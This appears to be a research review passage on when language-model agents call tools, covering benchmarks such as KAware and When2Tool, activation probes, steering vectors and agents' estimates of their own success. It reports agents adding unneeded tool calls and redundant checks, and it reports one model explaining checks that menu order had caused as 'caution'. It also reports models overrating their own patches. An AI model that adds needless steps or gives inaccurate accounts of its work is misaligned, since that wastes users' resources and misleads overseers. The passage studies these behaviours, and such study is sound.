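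Their remedy was a small classifier that reads the record of the attempt and blocks calls that seem unlikely to help. For one model, it reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Across two models, it cut token use by about a third with little change in average accuracy. So even a simple classifier outside the agent could identify, to some extent, which calls to skip.

A call can do harm when the agent believes a faulty result. When Liu and colleagues inserted a false report that an object was missing from a picture, the probability the agent assigned to seeing the object fell from 0.99 to 0.14. Telling it to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised this only to 0.46. In tests of 14 models, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that the models adopted corrupted web search results 68% of the time on average, and often abandoned answers they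 got right without tools. An agent that assumes its tools are reliable overestimates $p_1$ and calls too often.

Having a tool available can make an agent less accurate even when it doesn't call the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, with and without a related tool that could not answer them. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Given a weather tool, for instance, it no longer identified an anemometer and replied that it could only provide weather information. Two models were almost unaffected, and adding one sentence to the instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy.

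Wu and colleagues used the model with no tool as their baseline. An agent that has a tool but doesn't call it may do worse than that baseline, which complicates the measurement of $p_0$.

### KAPRO and KAware

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAPRO (Knowing-Acting Quadrant Probe), a test of whether agents recognise that they need a tool and then act accordingly. Its dataset is called KAware.

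They started from descriptions of thousands of tools in existing benchmarks. Two language models sorted the tools by asking whether each one:

- changes something in the world, such as sending an email
- needs real-time data
- needs private data
- handles more data than a model can read at once
- does complex computation
- works with media that language models can't handle

If the answer to any question was yes, they labelled the tool external, meaning that a language model can't replace it. Otherwise, they labelled it internal. Translation and summarisation are typical internal functions.

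A language model then wrote tasks around one to three tools. In some tasks, the agent needs one tool's output as the input for the next (multi-hop), and in others the parts are independent (parallel). A hybrid task combines both kinds of function, such as naming the capital of France and reporting today's weather there. GPT-5 carried out the tasks, and Li and colleagues discarded those where another model judged that it had failed or that its tool use didn't fit the label. They kept 1,076 tasks:

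| Are tools needed? | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Parallel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (external) | 106 | 131 | 73 | 310 |
| For some parts (hybrid) | – | 311 | 57 | 368 |
| Never (internal) | 138 | 130 | 130 | 398 |

Each model takes two tests on every task. In the "knowing" test, it sees the task and the available tools but can't carry out the task. It marks each tool true if the tool is "essential for task completion" and false if its own abilities are enough. In the "acting" test, it receives the same task with the tools attached and is free to call them or not.

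Li and colleagues score both tests by Jaccard similarity, which compares the set of tools $X$ that the model chose with the set $T$ that the task needs:

$$J(X,T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

This is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the agent has a weather tool and a tool for country facts, and needs only the weather tool. It scores 1 for choosing only that tool, 1/2 for choosing both, and 0 for choosing neither. When no tool is needed, $T$ is empty, so the agent scores 1 if it chooses nothing and 0 otherwise.

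The Know-Act Joint Jaccard Score (KAS) is the harmonic mean of the average knowing score and the average acting score. On internal tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 68.09 for knowing and 32.66 for acting, which gives

$$\text{KAS} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{68.09} + \frac{1}{32.66}} = 44.15$$

The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average of 50.38 because it penalises a gap between the two scores. But KAS combines averages over all tasks, so a model can get credit for knowing on some tasks and acting well on others. GPT-5.5 did both correctly on only 22.61% of the internal tasks.

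### How 18 models scored

The table shows results for six of the 18 models. "Passed" is the share of internal tasks that GPT-4.1 judged the model to have completed.

| Model | KAS, external | KAS, hybrid | Knowing, internal | Acting, internal | KAS, internal | Passed, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.36 | 51.33 | 94.22 | 58.54 | 72.22 | 60.80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.90 | 63.14 | 68.09 | 32.66 | 44.15 | 86.68% |
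| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.75 | 64.64 | 36.68 | 41.25 | 38.83 | 58.79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.82 | 55.54 | 32.91 | 17.34 | 22.71 | 83.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 97.30 | 58.61 | 44.72 | 14.45 | 21.84 | 96.23% |
| Qwen3-max | 97.36 | 53.22 | 13.32 | 18.59 | 15.52 | 95.98% |

Most models scored around 90 or higher when every task needed tools, and all 18 scored above 96 on the knowing half. Scores fell sharply when no task needed tools. Qwen3-max completed 95.98% of the internal tasks but had a KAS of 15.52, because it reported needing tools, and used them, on most of those tasks.

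The high scores on external tasks are weak evidence of self-awareness. Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools only in a separate experiment, so the normal list seems to contain just the tools the task was written around. An agent that marked every tool as essential would then score 100 for knowing on external tasks, around 50 on hybrid tasks and 0 on internal ones, which means only the hybrid and internal tasks can distinguish judgement from this habit. Qwen3-max scored 98.82, 51.18 and 13.32, so it may have been doing little more than marking every tool as essential.

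Models that reason before answering tended to score higher overall, but the gain was mostly in knowing. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowing score on internal tasks rose from 29.15 to 44.72, while its acting score fell from 22.99 to 14.45. Qwen3-235B's acting score changed more, rising from 57.26 to 97.19 on external tasks and falling from 45.48 to 18.93 on internal ones. Reasoning seems to have made this model more likely to call tools in general, including on internal tasks, where it didn't need them.

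Tasks with several parts were usually harder. On internal tasks, GPT-5.5's KAS was 73.00 for single-hop, 29.80 for parallel and 25.47 for multi-hop. Qwen3-max fell from 27.77 on single-hop tasks to zero on the other two types. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since one unneeded tool reduces the score for an internal task to 0. A model that correctly rejects each tool 80% of the time would score 80 when offered one tool but only 51 when offered three. The decline was not universal. GPT-5 did much better on multi-hop internal tasks (78.53) than on parallel ones (45.99), and several models did slightly better on multi-hop hybrid tasks than on parallel ones.

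In another experiment, Li and colleagues added ten distractor tools, mostly from the same source as the relevant ones. On all three kinds of task, models became less likely to get both the judgement and the action right. On external tasks, they often still judged correctly that they needed a tool, but chose or used the wrong one. On hybrid tasks, the distractors also made them worse at judging which parts needed tools. This version is closer to ordinary use, where an agent may have dozens of tools and need only one.

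The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, and there appear to be no published KAware scores for later models. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 on external and hybrid tasks but did much worse on internal ones. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which its tool use matched the labels.

### Are the labels right?

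KAware uses the same labels for every model to mark whether a task needs a tool, as SMART did with GPT-4o's labels. The theory of Wang and colleagues shows that shared labels are safe only when every model in the group can do the task without a tool, or none can. For tasks in between, such as a difficult calculation, the right label depends on the model. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by running each model without the tool, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also checks its difficulty levels against what models can solve unaided.

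As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the boundary also moves as models improve. Three of their six criteria concern the world and should stay valid, because training can't send an email or give a model today's weather. The other three concern the limits of what current models can read, compute and perceive. Labels based on those will go out of date, so Li and colleagues plan to keep revising them.

The pass rates suggest that some internal labels may already be wrong. Nine of the 18 models used tools on more than 70% of the internal tasks, and all nine passed at least 83% of them. Of the nine that used tools less, seven passed only 58.5% to 60.8%. If the tools were unnecessary, the models that used them less shouldn't have done so much worse. Perhaps the tools helped, in which case many of the calls that KAware counts as errors might be justified under the decision rule. Or the grading may have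 favoured answers that resembled GPT-5's reference answers. Models as different as GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same pass rate, which also points to a problem with the tasks or the grading. Comparing each model with and without tools on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

Language models did most of the building and grading of KAware, so their mistakes and preferences could affect the results. Three human annotators checked samples and agreed with the automatic labels for about 90% of 400 tools, and with the finished labels for 96% of 141 tasks. Agreement was lowest for hybrid tasks, at 40 out of 44. These checks make widespread mislabelling less likely. But the annotators applied the same criteria as the language models, so they couldn't detect a tool that meets the definition of "internal" but still improves the answer.

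### Can an unneeded call be a sensible check?

A difference between a model's results on KAPRO's knowing and acting tests isn't always a failure to act on what it knows. In the knowing test, the model judges which tools are essential, while the acting test shows which ones it finds useful. An agent could reasonably decide that a translation tool is not essential and then use it anyway, especially as the acting test doesn't mention any penalty for calls. Even if a call carries a penalty of 0.01 and success is worth 10, the decision rule favours calling whenever the tool raises the chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points.

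Clear instructions seem to greatly reduce unneeded tool calls. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 professional tasks, with a prompt that told them when to call a tool and when to answer directly. Seventeen of the models made unneeded calls on at most 1.61% of the 250 tasks that required none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unneeded calls and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them on 1.2% of these tasks, though without such guidance both had used tools on more than three quarters of KAware's internal tasks. The other two models, both older Llama models, still called tools on 78% and 98% of the tasks that required none. All 19 models also skipped some calls they needed, between 12% and 29% of them. The two studies used different tasks, so the prompt may not explain the whole contrast, but much of the overuse in KAware could reflect the models' assumptions about the drawbacks of calling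 a tool.

Extra checks can be defended as caution only if models make them when checking could help. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door, a list showing which key currently worked, and an optional tool for inspecting keys. The model was told that an inspection would only repeat the list, but it still inspected a key before opening the door in 14 of 48 sessions. When an unrelated exchange about penguins came before the task, it inspected a key in none of 48 sessions. It opened the door every time in both conditions.

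The order of the tools also mattered. In a version with two working keys, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top of the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. When Yin later asked about a few of these sessions, the model attributed its checks to caution and never mentioned the menu. This is one model in one artificial task, but neither penguins nor menu order affects whether a check is worthwhile. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on the models' internals: the agent setup creates a default tendency to call tools, which the meaning of a request can then suppress.

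## Do models hold knowledge of their limits that their actions do not show?

In the KAPRO test, some models judged correctly that they needed no tool and then called one anyway. Researchers have looked for a similar mismatch inside the model, between what its activations contain and what it does. Suppose an agent's activations show that it needs a calculator, yet it works out the answer without one and gets it wrong. A designer would only need to read that signal and act on it, not teach the agent to assess itself. Researchers usually read such signals with a linear probe.

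### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). This list is the token's hidden state. To build a probe for tool need, researchers first run the model on many tasks without tools and label each task 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. They then record the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer. Finally, they look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the following estimate as close as possible to the labels:

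$$p(\text{tool needed} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, a weighted sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The model itself doesn't change. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) applies the same formula to the hidden state at the end of a tool call to detect whether the call is wrong.

One probe described below has 59,392 weights and 900 training examples, so it could fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only by its score on tasks it has not seen.

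A probe can find information that has not yet affected the model's choice of words, which Qiao and colleagues' layer analysis of KnowSelf cannot do. The probe's weights $w$ also define a direction in hidden-state space, and researchers can shift a hidden state along that direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What a good score proves

If a probe scores well on new tasks, the hidden states contain information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because the model computes its hidden states from the prompt, and they also carry the prompt's obvious features. A probe could score well on multiplication problems just by detecting the number of digits.

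Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, checked for this problem. They predicted which tool a request needed by comparing the model's hidden state with its average hidden state for each tool. A separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. On a test with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, and predictions from three models' hidden states were right 43% to 77% of the time.

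They also shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer even though the request stayed the same. If a reading reflects the model's own choice, it should change when the answer does. For Gemma 3 4B, the reading matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times, which is no better than chance.

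Even information about the model itself may not affect its choices, much as a thermometer can detect a fever before the patient notices it.

### When2Tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Chung-En Sun, Linbo Liu and colleagues present a benchmark called When2Tool. Its 18 environments test whether a model can tell when a calculation is too large, when it doesn't know a fact, and when a procedure is too long to follow reliably. Fifteen environments have single-step tasks, and three require a chain of three tool calls. Every environment has easy, medium and hard versions. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented event that no model can know. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

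The models overused tools when they were available. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy single-step tasks. Sun and colleagues tried several instructions to reduce the number of calls, with and without asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool. The table shows average changes from the default prompt on 2,250 single-step tasks. The last row is their own method, Probe and Prefill.

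| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 | −0.06 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −8.4 | −0.46 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly", with reasoning first | −19.7 | −1.00 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −28.7 | −0.71 |
| Probe and Prefill | −1.7 | −0.48 |

The instructions gave only coarse control. Asking models to make only necessary calls changed almost nothing, and asking them to make calls sparingly suppressed useful calls along with useless ones. The request for sparing use lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on hard tasks and 6.3 on easy ones, although it saved fewer calls on the hard tasks.

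Yet a probe on the hidden states from all layers predicted whether each model needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Probe and Prefill uses this prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply. If the predicted need is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the reply and may still do the opposite of what that sentence says. With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut tool calls by 38% on average and added less than a millisecond per task.

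The average loss was 1.7 points, but results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The larger Llama model responded much the same whichever opening sentence it got, and its accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.2% at every threshold tested. Its gain therefore seems to come from having an opening sentence at all, and is little evidence about the probe.

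Sun and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B had to reason first, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% and it made almost no tool calls, though the probe could still detect when it needed a tool. They conclude that the model had knowledge it could not express. But they also report that the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. This looks more like a formatting failure, since the models did express a need for the tool.

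The comparison is fairer on the Qwen models. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 83.4% using about 1,025 calls, and Probe and Prefill scored 84.8% with the same number. The probe's advantage is clearer in other comparisons on this model. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% when the probe chose the opening sentence and 87.1% when the choice was based on asking the model whether it could solve the task alone. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on up to 6,000 examples that showed a direct answer where it had succeeded without tools and a tool call where it had failed. Its calls barely changed, from 0.94 per task to between 0.94 and 1.00. The activations do seem to contain more information about whether a tool is needed than this model's answers do, and ordinary training didn't easily turn that information into behaviour.

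### Is the probe reading self-knowledge or difficulty?

A trillion-scale multiplication looks hard even to someone who knows nothing about the particular model. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B solely to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's results. At a similar number of calls, it led to an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.8% for the original probe. The small difference may be due to model-specific information, but the original probe was also trained on 900 examples, including medium tasks, instead of 600. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the original probe works independently of surface signs of difficulty.

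The readings were less accurate on tasks that researchers had not designed around clear levels of difficulty. On six existing sets of search questions, the When2Tool probe, without retraining, had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.80. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) predicted before each step whether a tool was needed, and were right on 75% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma. Their predictions missed needed tools about as often as they flagged unneeded ones.

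Some of the savings on search questions can also be achieved by changing the prompt, without a probe. With a probe trained on HotpotQA questions, Probe and Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches on 250 test questions from 802 to 404. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut them to 367. Accuracy was 28.8% with the probe and 26.0% with the instruction, a difference of seven questions.

### Tool need defined by each model's own results

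When2Tool's labels come from one unaided attempt at each task, which a model may pass or fail by luck. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used ten. For a model $f$ and a question $x$, their label is

$$n_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f \text{ answers } x \text{ correctly in all ten runs} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

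A label of 1 means that the model needs a tool. This is a strict standard. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so many questions it nearly always answers correctly count as needing a tool. The label also doesn't show whether the tool would help.

They gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, and compared each model's tool calls with its labels. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the mismatch for a model that never used the tool.

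| Model and task | Needed call not made | Unneeded call made | Total mismatch | Mismatch with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
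| Qwen3-4B, facts | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, never calling the tool would have matched the model's needs better than its actual choices did. A general preference for or against tools can't explain this, because Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but tended to search too little, while Qwen3-4B tended to do the opposite.

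### Where does the error arise?

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The second probe worked at nearly every layer. The first worked fairly well on arithmetic but less well on factual questions. They explain that a long expression looks difficult, while a question about an obscure fact may be short and plain. This suggests that the arithmetic probe partly detects how difficult the text looks.

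They then compared the directions of the two probes. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if at right angles. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions were partly aligned, but at the last token in the late layers, just before the model produces its first word, they were nearly at right angles. In a check on Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine in the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for facts.

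Cheng and colleagues take this to explain why models fail to act on their needs, but it may largely restate the mismatch between need and action. Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on 26% of the problems where it needed to and 14% of those where it didn't. Probes trained on two labels this weakly related will tend to point in different directions, whatever the mechanism.

Next, they compared the actual need on individual questions with the need estimated by the probe at the last token of the final layer and with the model's action. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the action was wrong. They conclude that the main problem is turning recognition into action, and call this a "knowing-doing gap". Many mismatches occurred when the probe's estimate was close to 0 or 1, so they were not limited to borderline cases.

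This conclusion depends on treating the probe's output as the model's own judgement. Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on the true labels, so it is right about most questions. Any error in the model's behaviour on those questions then looks like a failure to act on knowledge, even if the model never uses the information that the probe extracts. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about need is correlational.

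Cheng and colleagues also asked each model directly, before it solved a problem, whether it needed a tool. The answers were poor. On arithmetic, their correlation with actual need was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 would be perfect. But the models mostly acted on their answers, contradicting them on only 2% to 20% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B said that it needed no search for any of the factual questions and then never searched.

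A designer can use the probe's information whether or not the models do. Cheng and colleagues forced a call when the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, though taking away the calculator would have reduced it to about 14%. The probe improved more on such fixed rules with Llama-3.1-8B, whose mismatch fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, compared with about 41% for never calling and 59% for always calling. On factual questions, the mismatch fell to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 26% to 28% for never calling. These figures measure agreement with the labels, not how many more questions the models answered correctly.

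### Changing the decision from inside

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the corresponding activations while leaving the prompt alone. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size have little effect, the activations probably affect the decision. Cheng and colleagues did this along the direction of their probe for action. Pushing hidden states towards or away from a call corrected at least 94% of the mismatched cases in seven of eight tests, and 66% in the other.

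Xijie Gong, Tingxu Han and colleagues studied the mechanism in more detail in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool, used 300 to find the mechanism and tested it on the other 200.

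First, they copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from a "write" request into the matching "discuss" request, one layer at a time. At layer 24 of 36, this made the model call the tool every time. They then averaged the difference between the two hidden states at that layer:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

Adding this "tool-call vector" to the hidden state raised the share of "discuss" requests that led to a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the share for "write" requests from 100% to 0%. In a separate test at the same layer, a random vector of equal length produced calls on 18.7% of "discuss" requests and prevented only 2.3% of calls on "write" requests.

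The same vector changed when Qwen3-8B called tools in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70% of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, though the strength of their effects varied. In the customer-service conversations, adding the vector produced calls on 92% of turns for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but only 7.5% for Qwen3.5-4B.

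They also studied how a request suppresses the model's default tendency to call tools. The average probability of a call was 85% with a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.4% with a verb such as "discuss". They used an auxiliary network to split part of the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 simple components. Switching off the effect of five of these components raised calls on "discuss" requests from 3% to 25.5%.

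The study also shows that a probe can read information many layers before the model's decision forms. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request from layer 1, but the state that controlled the call formed mainly in layers 20 to 23. A good probe score at layer 1 would have shown only that the model had encoded the verb.

The tool-call vector controls whether the model calls a tool, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model knows its limits. Users want different things when they say "write" and "discuss", and the model may be equally able to do both. Calls also depend on the available tool, as "review" led to a call on 4% of requests when the model could write files and on 100% when it could submit a review. To connect this mechanism with self-knowledge, researchers would have to change the activations that represent need and see whether the model's calls change.

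Cheng and colleagues didn't try this because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what a model believes about its needs. That is a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of belief. The test would still show whether the need direction influences the decision, because the model's calls are visible.

Other studies have separated beliefs from actions in games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated what agents believed about simple grid worlds and found that some failures seemed to come from how agents used the information they had. An agent given reasoning copied from another decision acted in line with that reasoning, but changing activations gave only limited control.

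*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers the objection that a model may not use what a probe reads. The paper argues that if an accurate, easily readable estimate is present when the model decides, failing to use it is a belief-action gap, whatever the mechanism. It also reports the gap for beliefs that the model had stated in words. This is a reasonable definition of wasted information and is enough for a designer who wants to build a monitor, but a gap in this sense doesn't show that the model has assessed its own ability.

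A better-informed monitor may not improve the agent. In 20 simulated airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the tool each model had chosen with the one its hidden state indicated. Across five models, the changes in success rates ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points, and none was statistically significant.

### Predicting success from activations

Most of this work concerns single questions or decisions, but an agent also needs to judge a whole attempt. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the activations of three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had up to ten turns to complete tasks in a Bash command line, query an SQL database or write Python functions. Programs checked whether each attempt succeeded.

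They tested two ways of predicting success. Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) measures how the hidden state moves during the attempt, for example how sharply it changes between an action and the feedback on it, and summarises this movement in 28 numbers. The Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the final-layer hidden state $a_t$ at the end of each action and averages these states over the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$:

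$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}} a_t$$

It leaves out the command that submits the answer, compresses the average to 64 numbers and trains a linear probe on them. For comparison, Mammen and colleagues used the average probability the model gave to its own words, and HTC, an existing method that extracts 48 features from those probabilities. The table shows AUROC for predicting success on tasks not used to train the predictor.

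| Model and environment | Average word probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
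| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

ARP was best in eight of the nine settings. LTD was less consistent and fell below HTC in four. Activations therefore added information beyond word probabilities, mainly through the content of the hidden states at each action and less through the path those states took.

For DeepSeek on Python, predictions from average word probability were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of only 0.002. But they barely distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.520, close to chance.

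Mammen and colleagues suggest using their probe, ARP, during a task to catch failures before an action takes effect. However, ARP's scores come from averages over complete attempts, so they don't show how well it would work partway through. Each model also attempted each task only once, so we can't tell whether the probe detected attempts that had gone wrong or just tasks that the model usually fails.

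In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show how much this distinction can matter. In one of their examples, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, using no information about the attempt itself, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, it scores 0.5 because it gives every attempt the same number.

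This is a serious problem in large datasets, because nearly all the pairs AUROC compares come from different tasks. In the data Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only the difficulty of each task for each model reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions scored about 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on hidden states were also weak at this early stage.

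Knowing that a task is usually too hard still helps an agent decide whether to start or call a tool, but it helps much less in deciding whether the current attempt has gone wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that signs of trouble in a particular attempt were clearer later in the attempt and stronger in weaker agents. Mammen and colleagues used small models and complete attempts, so their probe may well have picked up some of those signs. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks could show how many.

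## Can an agent predict whether it will succeed?

Reading an agent's activations requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled attempts. It's simpler to ask the model for P(IS), the chance that an agent built on it will complete a task. Most models give estimates that are far too high. Training can lower them, but it's harder to teach a model to give low estimates specifically to the attempts that are likely to fail.

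### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across four files.

A second instance of the model that did the work made the estimates. It could read files and search the project's history, but it couldn't run code or tests. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the project, and afterwards it saw the project with the finished patch applied. In another variation, it had to look for bugs in the patch before it gave its estimate.

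| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

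Answering 35% for every task would have given GPT-5.2-Codex a Brier score of 0.23. Its own estimates scored worse, between 0.31 and 0.40. The other two models also did worse than a constant guess, Gemini by a very wide margin.

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the judge. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the judge put the chance of success at 45% before the attempt, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The judge that saw the tidy patch put it at 82%, but the patch failed. With 100 tasks, however, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the difference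 could easily be chance. Several of the scores in the table are indistinguishable from guessing.

The search for bugs raised the cost of a judgement from $0.23 to $0.52. It gave the best-calibrated estimates for GPT and Claude and the least overconfident ones for all three models. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that didn't (12 points). A standard statistical rescaling of GPT's ordinary estimates worked better, reducing its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). That would make them better at telling good patches from bad, but neither difference is statistically significant.

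The judge has no memory of doing the work, so this experiment tests whether a model can assess work by another instance of the same model. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average chance of success of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT does complete more of these tasks, so the ratings may simply reflect better work. Kaddour and colleagues instead interpret GPT's ratings as self-preference and Gemini's as the opposite.

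### How confidence changes during an attempt

Kaddour and colleagues also showed the judge the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Between the 25% and 75% points, GPT's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, and Claude's fell from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate. They call this "cold feet". The lower estimates did little to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, because estimates fell in both groups and the two averages stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell further in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the attempts progressed.

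*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, reports an experiment in which ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident, and more overconfident, as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

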